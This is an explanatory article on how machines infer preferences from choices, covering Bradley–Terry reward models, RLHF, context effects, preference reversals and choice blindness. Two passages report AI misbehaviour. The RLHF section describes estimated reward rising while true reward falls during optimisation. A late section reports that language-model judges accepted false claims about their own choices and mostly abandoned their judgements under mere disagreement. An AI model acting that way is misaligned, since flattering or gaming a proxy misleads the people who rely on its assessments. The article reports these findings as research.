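# Why machines misjudge what people need and value

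## How a machine infers what a person wants

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from indirect evidence, such as purchases, clicks, ratings and typed words. Streaming services use it to pick the next film, and developers use it to train chatbots to give answers that users will like. Economists were early to use it, in studies of shoppers and commuters. Their basic idea, revealed preference, is that someone who takes the train when she could have taken a bus shows that she prefers the train. Computer scientists have since adopted this idea and much of its mathematics, and call it preference learning.

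An AI system needs an exact description of its task, but people find complicated tasks hard to describe. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present preference learning as the solution. People choose between examples, and the machine works out the description from their choices. Researchers have used this method to teach machines to hand objects to people, play Atari games and summarise text.

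Critics reply that the resulting estimates are prone to error because choices change with context, people and societies are hard to predict, and a model built to explain choices may leave out what people value or need.

### Preference, value and need

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A value is something a person believes, on reflection, is worth pursuing or respecting, whether or not a given choice shows it. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want or ask for it.

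What a person wants, values and needs can each favor a different meal. Suppose a woman uses a delivery app that offers a bacon burger, lentil and barley soup, and grilled fish with rice. She comes home tired, ranks the burger first and orders it most nights. She also believes that eating animals is wrong, and would say so in a calmer moment, but only the soup fits that belief. She has undiagnosed coeliac disease, so the gluten in the bun and the barley damages her gut, and only the fish is safe for her.

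Suppose a woman who doesn't know she has an intestinal disease has ordered burgers through an app for a year, and the app now puts the burger at the top of her screen. The app may be right about her preference, but it would be wrong if she preferred the soup and ordered the burger only because the soup usually ran out by eight o'clock. Even if the app predicts every order correctly, it can misjudge her values, because those are what she would stand by on reflection, and a year of burger orders is poor evidence of that. What she needs depends on the state of her intestine, and a blood test would be better evidence of that than her orders or her sincere answers, since she doesn't know about the disease.

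Preferences are distinct from choices. The economic theorists Rubinstein and Salant treat preferences as mental attitudes that exist even when nobody is choosing anything. For example, a man can prefer spring to autumn, or rank the actions he could take if he became emperor of Rome. De Peuter and colleagues likewise use "preference" for something hidden, the person's utility function, and "choice" for the visible behaviour. A utility function assigns each option or outcome a number, with higher numbers meaning better for the person. Machine learning researchers usually call it a reward function.

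### From a choice to an action

A machine infers what a person wants from their choices, such as which option they pick from a set or which of two answers they mark as better. It uses a choice model, a formula for how likely a person is to pick each option given how much they value each one (its utility). The machine cannot observe these utilities directly, so it estimates them by finding the utilities that would make the observed choices most likely. It then acts to make the estimated utility high, for example when booking a trip or wording an answer.

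People's choices can mislead a machine that learns from them. People who rate chatbot answers work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that developers can take the losing answer in a comparison from an older version of the system, a deliberately bad generator or human writers, and that this decision also determines which distinctions the machine can learn.

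A machine with a faulty model of how people choose will misinterpret even honest choices. Suppose the woman with the delivery app tends to tap whatever is listed first. If the model doesn't account for position, the machine will mistake this habit for a taste for burgers when burgers are listed first.

The utilities are also uncertain because a choice shows which option a person picked but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how this affects chatbots. If most of the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be polite or detailed, the fitted scores can be higher for polite or detailed answers everywhere, even where people chose for other reasons.

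A small error in the estimate of what a person wants does little harm when a machine only makes predictions, but a machine that acts on the estimate by searching for the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one whose score is too high. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that as training moves a chatbot further from its starting point, the estimated reward typically keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then declines.

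### Luce's choice axiom and the Bradley–Terry model

The strict form of revealed preference requires consistent choices, so someone who picks the train over the bus and the car must also pick the train when only the train and the bus are available. People are not this consistent. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects failed to repeat their choice when offered the same options again. Most models therefore assign each option a probability of being chosen.

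Duncan Luce proposed the best-known rule for such probabilities in the late 1950s. Let A be a set of options, B a smaller set inside it, and a an option in B. Luce's choice axiom states that

P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(the pick from A falls in B).

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, show that this is equivalent to a simpler condition: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If commuters pick the train over the bus at odds of two to one, those odds should survive the arrival of a tram, a taxi or a bicycle. Luce also proved what form the probabilities must then take. Provided that every option has some chance of beating every other in a straight pair, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed score s such that

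P(a from A) = exp(s(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over all the options in A.

With two options this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry had published in 1952:

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The log-odds that people choose one option over another equal the difference between the options' scores. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London. The odds are 7 to 3, so the difference is ln(7/3), about 0.85. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90 to 10 split gives ln 9, about 2.2.

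In the formula, 0.85 is only the difference between the two trips' utilities, so utilities of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 10.85 and 10. A traveller who dreads both cities can produce the same difference as one who longs for both. De Peuter and colleagues multiply the utilities by an extra factor, β, which represents how reliably people take the better option. The 0.85 is then β times the difference in utility, and choices alone cannot determine the two separately under this formula. A 70 to 30 split could come from reliable choosers who find the trips nearly equal or from erratic choosers who see a large difference between them.

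### How the formula trains chatbots

Chatbot developers use the same model on a large scale. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that imitates human raters by scoring a system's outputs. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores, without letting it drift too far from the fine-tuned model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often make the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

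Training then lowers the following quantity, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer),

with the Bradley–Terry formula supplying P. Let 70 of 100 raters favour the first of two answers. A score gap of 0 gives an average loss of 0.693, a gap of 2 gives 0.727, and a gap of 0.85 gives 0.611, which is the lowest possible. So training pulls the two scores towards the gap that reproduces the split. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the method as a binary logit, a standard economic model of choice between two options, with chatbot answers here in place of goods or journeys.

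The Bradley–Terry model's simplicity limits what it can represent. It gives an answer the same score whatever the answer is compared with, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and that one score has to cover helpfulness, safety and everything else raters care about. The score also doesn't show how raters disagreed. A 70 to 30 split could come from 100 people who each lean mildly towards the first answer, or from 70 who are certain of it and 30 who are certain of the other, and the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85 either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that pooling many raters does not yield a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whom the developers sampled and on the rule that combines the raters' choices.

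The same step also mixes values with preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the procedure treats every rating alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing liking. A rater cannot indicate how strongly she feels, or separate what she would enjoy from what she thinks is good for the public. Raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, had to weigh helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training turned their verdicts into a single reward. In the supper example, such ratings would combine the burger and the soup into one score, in which the fish would hardly figure.

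### When the other options change the choice

Under Luce's axiom, adding an option should not change the odds of choosing one existing option over another, which can be tested. A context effect occurs when the other options available change how people choose between options that have themselves stayed the same. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, identify three main kinds and illustrate them with bicycles that differ only in weight and price. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose a light bicycle weighs 7 kg and costs £2,000, and a cheap one weighs 10 kg and costs £1,000.

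- The similarity effect: a new option that resembles an old one, without being clearly better or worse, takes its share mainly from that one. A bicycle of 7.2 kg at £1,900 draws buyers from the light bicycle, and the cheap one gains ground on it.
- The attraction effect: a new option that is clearly inferior to one old option, but not to the other, raises the share of the option that beats it. A bicycle of 10.5 kg at £1,100 loses to the cheap bicycle on both counts, and sales of the cheap one go up. Psychologists call the inferior option the decoy and the option that it helps the target.
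- The compromise effect: an extreme new option turns an old one into the middle choice and so raises its share. A bicycle of 13 kg at £500 leaves the £1,000 bicycle looking moderate.

Experimenters have reported context effects in people, monkeys, frogs and honey bees. However, Spektor and colleagues report that rearranging the same information on a screen can make all three kinds of effect vanish or reverse.

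The standard illustration of similarity involves two kinds of bus. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that a car and a bus take equally long, so half the commuters use each. The company then paints some of its red buses blue. With equal scores for all three options, Luce's formula gives each a third, so the car's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. But if commuters do not care about colour, half would still drive and a quarter would take each kind of bus. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) credits the puzzle to the economist Daniel McFadden; Gul and colleagues trace the underlying objection to Gérard Debreu in 1960.

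In an example from Gul and colleagues, the inferred ranking of bus and train depends on which options the traveller is offered. When she chooses between one bus and a train, she takes the bus 60 per cent of the time, whatever its colour. When she chooses among buses in three colours and a train, she takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. From the paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model ranks any bus above the train by ln(60/40), about 0.41. From the larger set, Luce's formula ranks the train above any bus by ln(40/20), about 0.69. The scores from the pairs would also predict that she takes the train only 18 per cent of the time when all four are on offer, less than half the true figure. Her choices are rational and stable. She somewhat prefers buses to trains and doesn't care about colour, so the error comes entirely from the formula.

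The attraction effect is harder to explain away. De Peuter and colleagues offer a hypothetical choice between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Paris gets 70 per cent of the choices and London gets 30. They then add a third trip, identical to the London one except that the coffee is not free. Nobody has a reason to prefer it to the other London trip, yet adding it raises the share for London with free coffee to 40 per cent.

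No set of fixed scores allows this. Write p, l and d for the scores of Paris, London with coffee and London without. Before the decoy arrives, the share of London with coffee is

exp(l) ÷ (exp(p) + exp(l)) = 0.30,

and afterwards it is

exp(l) ÷ (exp(p) + exp(l) + exp(d)).

Adding the decoy leaves the numerator unchanged and increases the denominator, because exp(d) is positive for any d. The share must therefore fall below 30 per cent, however low the decoy's score. Letting the scores vary between travellers, or from day to day, still cannot make the share rise. Anyone who scores London with coffee highest among three trips would also score it highest among two, so adding a third trip can draw people away from it but cannot bring anyone to it. Varying scores can, however, explain the bus example. A traveller whose liking for buses and trains varies from day to day, and who picks a colour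 at random on her bus days, produces exactly the shares that Gul and colleagues describe.

De Peuter and colleagues use the customary term "preference reversal" for the coffee case, although Paris may well stay in front. If nobody takes the decoy, Paris still leads by 60 to 40, and the inferred gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41 without changing sign. In a closer contest, the sign can change. Suppose Paris leads London with coffee by 55 to 45 when they are the only options, but trails it by 40 to 60 when the decoy is added and nobody chooses it. The inferred gap in favour of Paris is ln(55/45), or +0.20, without the decoy and ln(40/60), or −0.41, with it. A machine that learned from the choices made without the decoy would book Paris, and one that learned from the choices made with it would book London, for the same people and the same two trips.

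Pooling the data does not fix the inference. If the decoy appeared on half of the screens, Paris wins 47.5 per cent of the time overall and the gap is −0.10. If it appeared on a quarter of them, Paris wins 51.25 per cent and the gap is +0.05. The sign depends on how often the travel site displayed a bad offer, so a million more bookings would make the estimate more precise without making it a measure of preference. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its assumptions exclude the truth, and more data need not correct the resulting error.

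### Five views of where the errors come from

Researchers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about why cases like these occur. One view is that people have stable preferences that crude formulas get wrong, and that better models of how people choose will recover what they value. Another is that many preferences do not exist until someone asks for them, so the list of trips helps create the ranking it was meant to uncover. A more general objection is that behaviour alone can never reveal values, because the same behaviour fits many different combinations of aims and mistakes. Others think the trouble is that people's lives and societies are hard to forecast by any method. A final view is that values and needs are not preference rankings, so even a perfect account of what the woman with the delivery app would order from any menu could leave out her conscience and her illness.

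## The case that better models of choice will recover people's values

On this view, context effects are a measurement problem. Each person has a fairly stable utility function, and her choices are evidence about it, but tiredness, haste and the other options on offer distort that evidence. A machine with an accurate model of the distortion can infer her utilities from her choices, just as a navigator can steer by a compass she knows is four degrees off.

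*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the usual model, in which each choice reflects a hidden utility plus some noise. People choose inconsistently for different reasons, which call for different corrections to the model. A shopper may be unable to tell apart two wines of nearly equal utility, or may have conflicting aims, such as saving money and impressing guests.

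A model of this kind recovers utilities, which match a person's values only if she would endorse on reflection the aims behind her choices.

### How a decoy can sway someone with stable preferences

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that the attraction effect is what one should expect from people who want the best option but cannot work out exactly what each option is worth. They are replying to researchers who have taken the effect as a sign that people are irrational or have no stable preferences.

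In an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, people chose between gamble A, an 83 per cent chance of $12, and gamble B, a 67 per cent chance of $15. The gambles are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average, so few people could tell at a glance which is better. Wedell added a decoy with a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than one of the two. The decoy was either a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than B, or a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is worse than A. In about 20 per cent of cases, people chose B when the decoy was worse than B, and A when it was worse than A.

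Howes and colleagues model such a choice in three steps:

1. The person estimates what each gamble is worth, with some random error.
2. She compares the gambles one attribute at a time, noting whether each chance or prize is higher, lower or about the same. This is easier than multiplying chances by prizes, though she sometimes gets it wrong.
3. She combines the estimates and comparisons with her experience of what gambles are usually like, and picks the gamble with the highest expected value.

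The decoy, D, affects the choice through its comparison with B. Suppose someone knows nothing about options A, B and D. There are six possible rankings, all equally likely, and B is above A in half of them. She then learns that B beats D, which rules out three rankings and leaves B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D. B is above A in two of those three, so the chance that B is better than A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although no option's utility has changed.

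The same thing happens when she has rough estimates to start from. Suppose, with invented figures, that gambles of this sort are worth $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $2, and that her estimates contain errors of the same size. She estimates A at $10.80, B at $10.40 and the decoy at $10.00. Half the variation in her estimates is error, so she should move each one halfway back towards the average, to $10.40, $10.20 and $10.00, and choose A. Then she notices that B beats the decoy on both chance and prize. Her best estimate of B rises to about $10.94, and she should now choose B. (Comparing A with the other two tells her little, because A has the better chance and the smaller prize each time.)

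The model predicts no reversals when the estimates contain no error, and more reversals as the errors grow. In simulations with noisy estimates, choosers who also used the comparisons won more on average than those who relied on the estimates alone, so ignoring the decoy would mean losing useful information.

This explanation works less well for the trips to Paris and London. The proof treats the decoy as a separate option that the person knows nothing about. A traveller who recognises it as the same London trip without the coffee learns only that free coffee is better than none. That is no reason to prefer London, because the Paris trip includes free coffee too.

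### How well the model describes people

After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, their model matched Wedell's results to within 1.2 percentage points on average. It also reproduced a control condition in which the decoy offered a smaller prize than either gamble and had no effect. When they adjusted the parameters without using the reversals, the model still predicted reversals in the right conditions, but more of them than people made.

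The model also implies that decoys should matter less when one option is much better, because even a rough estimate is then enough to identify it. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found that the attraction effect persisted when one option was worth somewhat more than the other and disappeared when the difference was large.

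Further support comes from a task with a correct answer. In the preprint *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 participants seven pairs of numbers in quick succession and paid them for picking the side with the higher average. Every condition used the same numbers but paired them differently. People were more accurate when the paired numbers were close in size. If they had added up each side separately, the pairing would have made no difference. But some people seemed to distort the differences between paired numbers, while others mainly became less reliable when the differences were large, so applying one correction to everyone would give wrong results for some of them.

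The model does worse with phantom decoys, options that people can see but cannot choose. It predicts that a phantom should make people less likely to choose the option it beats. Howes and colleagues cite one experiment on gambles with that result, but also a study of consumer goods that mostly found the opposite or no effect. In one experiment from that study, 27 of 262 participants shifted consistently in the predicted direction, while 79 shifted consistently the other way.

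### When the menu carries information

The options on offer can also inform people about the market. A buyer who knows nothing about stereos cannot tell whether a distortion figure of 0.05 per cent is good until she sees the figures for other models. Seeing them may change which stereo she chooses without changing her taste in sound.

Psychologists have tested this idea with two applicants for a programming job. The first had written 10 programs in the required language, and the second had written 70 but had worse grades. People who saw both applicants offered the second a higher salary. Among people who saw only one applicant, those who saw the first offered more than those who saw the second. Participants also guessed how much experience a typical applicant had, and their answers depended on whom they had seen. The researchers then gave these guesses to new participants, who each judged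 a single applicant, and the same reversal appeared.

A machine that treats every effect of the available options on a choice as a bias would therefore discard some sensible reasoning. To interpret a choice, it needs a model of what the chooser could have learned from the other options, including anything false, as when a shop stocks an overpriced stereo to make another look cheap.

*Learning What to Want* presents a rival theory, in which an option's value depends on the menu, and proposes a test. If a decoy reveals something about a stable preference, people should stick with their new choice after the decoy is removed. The rival theory predicts that they will switch back, and the paper cites evidence that experimenters can produce context effects repeatedly in the same people. A defender of stable preferences could answer that people forget the comparison once the decoy is out of sight.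 Both theories would then predict switching back, so the test could not distinguish between them.

### Turning the model into a learning method

Howes and colleagues' model predicts choices from known utilities, whereas preference learning has to infer utilities from choices, which takes far more computation. The machine can't observe a person's private estimates and comparisons, so it has to work out what she would have concluded from each set she might have made, then average over them all. For three gambles, Howes and colleagues sorted the possibilities into about 1.26 billion combinations and drew up to 50 billion random samples, all for a single utility function. To learn someone's tastes, a machine has to consider many such functions.

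De Peuter and colleagues replaced these calculations with two neural networks, which they trained on simulated choosers. Each simulated chooser had her own weights for the attributes, such as a hotel's price and rating, and her own rates of error. The first network learned to predict the expected utilities a chooser would arrive at from her noisy estimates and comparisons. On sets of three gambles, it ranked the options in the same order as the slow calculation 92 per cent of the time. The second network, which De Peuter and colleagues call a surrogate, learned to predict how likely a chooser was to pick each option, given her weights and rates of error. The machine then uses the surrogate in place of Luce's formula to estimate a real person's weights and rates of error from her choices.

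Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, learn context effects from data without assuming a psychological cause. Their linear context logit keeps the form of Luce's rule but lets the weights change with the menu. If x lists an option's features and m lists the average features of all the options on offer, then

utility of x = (w + A·m) · x.

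Here w contains the person's ordinary weights, and A is a table showing how each feature's average across the options changes the weight of every feature. In Tomlinson and Benson's example, a diner choosing among restaurants at average prices gives fast service and a good wine list a weight of 1 each. Among cheap restaurants, the weight on speed rises to 2 and the weight on wine falls to 0. Among expensive ones, speed gets 0 and wine gets 2. They fitted the model to hotel bookings and found that people tended to pick more expensive hotels when the options had higher star ratings, although they caution that this is only a correlation.

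Other researchers have modelled the menu's influence differently. Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano assume that people compare options only on the few features that vary most across the menu. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option raise or lower the utility of every other. They prove that choices from menus of a single size can never determine these effects. Suppose people offered three options choose them 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time. Luce's axiom implies that they would favour the first over the second by 8 to 1 if offered only those two, but under Seshadri and colleagues' model any odds would fit the data. Chatbot raters usually compare two answers at a time, so their choices alone could not determine this model either.

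### Results on four sets of human choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared these methods on four sets of human choices. In the first, people picked one of three hotels based on price and rating. In the second, they judged which of two voting districts had the more compact shape, which matters for laws against rigged boundaries. In the third, they chose among six imaginary cars with 21 features each, and in the fourth, they picked which of three properties was the best value for its rent. The researchers also tested a combined model, which adds the shifting weights of the linear context logit to their surrogate.

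The scores below are negative log-likelihoods on choices the models had not seen in training, so lower is better. The researchers calculated them like the loss for reward models, but summed the results instead of averaging them.

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combined model | Gain of best model over Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 | 6.5% |
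| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 | 4.5% |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 | 1.7% |
| Property | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 | 4.4% |

The combined model scored best on three of the four, tying with the surrogate on hotels. The linear context logit did best on cars, though its lead over the surrogate was not statistically significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets of cars to train the surrogate well. Bower and Balzano's model did no better than Bradley–Terry on any of the four.

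The size of the gains depends on the comparison. For the districts, the combined model raised the typical probability given to the option people chose from 52.8 per cent under Bradley–Terry to 54.4 per cent. This is a small improvement, but these choices are hard to predict. Guessing on all 5,376 choices between two districts would give a total log loss of about 3,726. Bradley–Terry reduces this by 294 and the combined model by 450, which is about 50 per cent more. The hotel and property studies used menus designed to produce context effects, so the gains on ordinary menus could be smaller.

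### Using known biases

A built-in theory of bias helps most when the machine has little data. De Peuter and colleagues used the recorded answers of 75 people from the property study to simulate an interview in which the machine chose the 25 most informative questions for each person. After the first question, their two models always predicted the person's remaining answers better than the other models. The linear context logit needs many more answers because it has to learn the common context effects, several of which are already built into the surrogate.

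Machines that learn from ratings also need to know what the raters are judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people who compare two recordings of behaviour. Suppose one recording shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning. A rater who judges outcomes will favour it, but one who judges decisions may not. A machine that assumes the wrong kind of rater will misjudge how good it is to buy lottery tickets. The paper proposes a model in which raters judge decisions, but suggests that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

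A machine can learn even from a person's hesitation if it models that hesitation correctly. A surgeon who operates on a tumour she is certain about shows only that she thinks the operation is worth doing. If she operates when the chance of a tumour is 10 per cent but not when it is 5 per cent, she must consider a missed tumour between 9 and 19 times as bad as a needless operation. This calculation assumes that she maximises expected utility. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies this kind of inference, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that people may not behave this way. If the surgeon overestimates small chances, the machine will infer that she fears missed tumours more than she does.

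Researchers have since applied models of human reasoning to harder decisions. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins and colleagues (2026) modelled how people decide who should receive a kidney. Their models were at least as accurate as earlier ones. In *Extending MDFT-RNN to Multi-Attribute Decisions*, Tate, Venable and Fries use a different theory, in which evidence for each option builds up over time and similar options suppress one another. They are extending it from choices with two attributes to choices with many. De Peuter and colleagues left chatbots for future work because their model covers only the comparison between two answers, and a rater has to read and interpret both answers first.

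### Whether the recovered utilities are right

A model can predict choices well and still get the utilities wrong, as the voting district data show. The political scientist Aaron Kaufman and his colleagues had also asked small groups of people to rank six sets of districts by compactness. To check the utilities they inferred from the paired choices, De Peuter and colleagues ranked the same districts by those utilities and compared the results with people's rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

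The linear context logit had predicted the paired choices better than Bradley–Terry, but its ranking of the districts correlated negatively with people's own (τ = −0.36). Bradley–Terry's τ was 0.16, the surrogate's was −0.17 and the combined model's was −0.04. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the models, which allow only one utility function for everyone, treated the disagreement as context effects or error. A flexible model can often fit a choice under either explanation, and a general proof shows that behaviour alone is not enough to separate people's aims from their mistakes.

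De Peuter and colleagues then added penalties that limited how much the models could attribute to context and to certain kinds of error. Agreement rose to 0.29 for the linear context logit, 0.53 for the combined model and 0.62 for the surrogate. At 0.62, the inferred ranking and people's own put about 81 of every 100 pairs of districts in the same order, compared with 58 for Bradley–Terry. This is the best evidence in their study that modelling human error brings a machine closer to what people think. But they tuned the penalties on one of the six rankings and included that ranking in the final test. Tuning them this way also requires a ranking, which a machine with only the paired choices would not have.

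Defenders of the approach can also point to parameter-recovery tests, in which researchers simulate people with known utilities and check whether the method finds them. De Peuter and colleagues simulated designers choosing between car crash structures, each of whom weighed three objectives differently. After about ten questions, the machine could recommend designs close to the best for that designer. They had similar success with drainage pipe networks.

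However, the simulated designers chose according to the surrogate itself, so the test shows that the method works if people choose as the surrogate predicts, but not whether they do. Bradley–Terry would pass the same kind of test if the simulated people obeyed Luce's axiom.

A more demanding test would use real people whose utilities the researchers already knew. Mezzadri and Woodford's number task comes close, because they paid participants according to the averages and could calculate which side was better. A method that worked there would have recovered a goal the experimenters had set. Researchers have no such answer for hotels or voting districts, so they can only compare what they infer from people's choices with other things the same people say or do.

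## The case that preferences are formed in the asking

Correcting a distorted choice makes sense only if the person had a ranking before anyone asked her to choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic came to doubt that people always have one. In their view, people form many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so asking in a different way can produce a different ranking.

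The view applies best to unfamiliar choices. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood contrast choosing a restaurant in a neighbourhood whose restaurants someone knows well with choosing one in a district she has never visited. In the familiar neighbourhood she can rely on settled preferences, but in the new district she has to compare the restaurants and work out what she wants. People who rate chatbot answers usually face an unfamiliar choice, because they have never seen either answer before.

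### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

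The 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers came from one utility function, a student who chose the safe bet would also ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

In 42.5 per cent of cases, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. In only 3 per cent did they choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher, whereas carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students' ratings of how strongly they preferred their chosen bets were as high when they later reversed themselves as when they didn't.

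Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards. The safe bet's $4 prize is already close to its average payoff, but the long shot's $16 prize is far above its own, and people don't lower it enough. On average, the students priced long shots $3.56 above what the bets were worth and safe bets 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting figure. In a further experiment with 49 pairs, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the relative size of the losses affected only their choices.

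Reversals were less common in that experiment, in which people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. The reversals persisted when 14 men played for real money and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. The psychologists also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

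The reversals violate the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference, which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) call procedure invariance in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*. A machine would give a student the safe bet if it learned from his choices and the long shot if it learned from his prices. The two sets of answers alone don't settle which is right. A defender of stable preferences can trust the choices and call the prices distorted, but someone else could trust the prices and say that the choices give too much weight to the odds.

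### Whether a rational chooser remains without the errors

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* that there may be no right answer to find. They object to a common picture in behavioural economics, in which each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by an error-prone psychology. On this picture, an economist who strips away the errors will find what the inner agent wants. Infante and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this agent exists or explained how error-free reasoning would give it preferences.

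Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if she knew everything about both foods, reasoned perfectly and had complete self-control, she might still feel more like cake when it was in front of her. She would be making no mistake of fact or logic, so correcting mistakes wouldn't stop her choice from depending on the layout of the counter.

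Some choices can be corrected even if preferences are formed in the asking. A customer who takes the fruit because she doesn't know it is rotten has made an ordinary mistake, and so has someone who picks the wrong side in Mezzadri and Woodford's number task. The bets are a less clear case. A student who saw that he had chosen one bet and priced the other higher might well revise an answer, but he could revise either one, and his new ranking would be a judgement he formed when he was shown the conflict.

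Developers face the same problem when they try to correct for users' biases. They can train a system on the preferences a user would have without those biases, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that treating one set of preferences as correct is itself a normative choice.

### Raters who did not notice a swapped answer

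If people form a preference on the spot, they may also hold it weakly afterwards. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. The psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty participants each saw 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice. Participants let 182 of the 200 swaps (91 per cent) pass, and 39 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus came to be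 linked with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

People who didn't object may still have had a preference. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, their reasons matched the answer they had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21 per cent, the reasons matched the swapped answer, so people were defending a choice they hadn't made. In 35.5 per cent, the reasons were too vague to match either. Language models sorted the reasons, though Wu also checked the sorting by hand.

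Participants had also made their choice before the swap. In ordinary training, developers record the choice without a swap, so the 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. To test whether the choices themselves were unstable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again, which the paper leaves for future work.

The study is a preprint by a single author, with a small sample. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons, so they had to rely on memory. Professional raters often see both answers throughout and don't have to write reasons.

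### Language models as judges

Developers can use language models in place of human raters, so Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers each. Each model picked an answer and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

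The models could check the false statement against their earlier reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give a choice without reasons at the start, four of the fifteen accepted the statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models rejected the statement almost every time in both versions.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider, without misstating its original choice. Across thirteen models (a coding error spoiled the test for two others), the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time. So models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice when someone disagreed. None of the fifteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

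### How corrupted labels escape notice

Wu also trained reward models on a public set of 160,800 comparisons after flipping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers fell by half when Wu flipped 16.3 per cent of the labels for a small model, or 32.6 per cent for a larger one. Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

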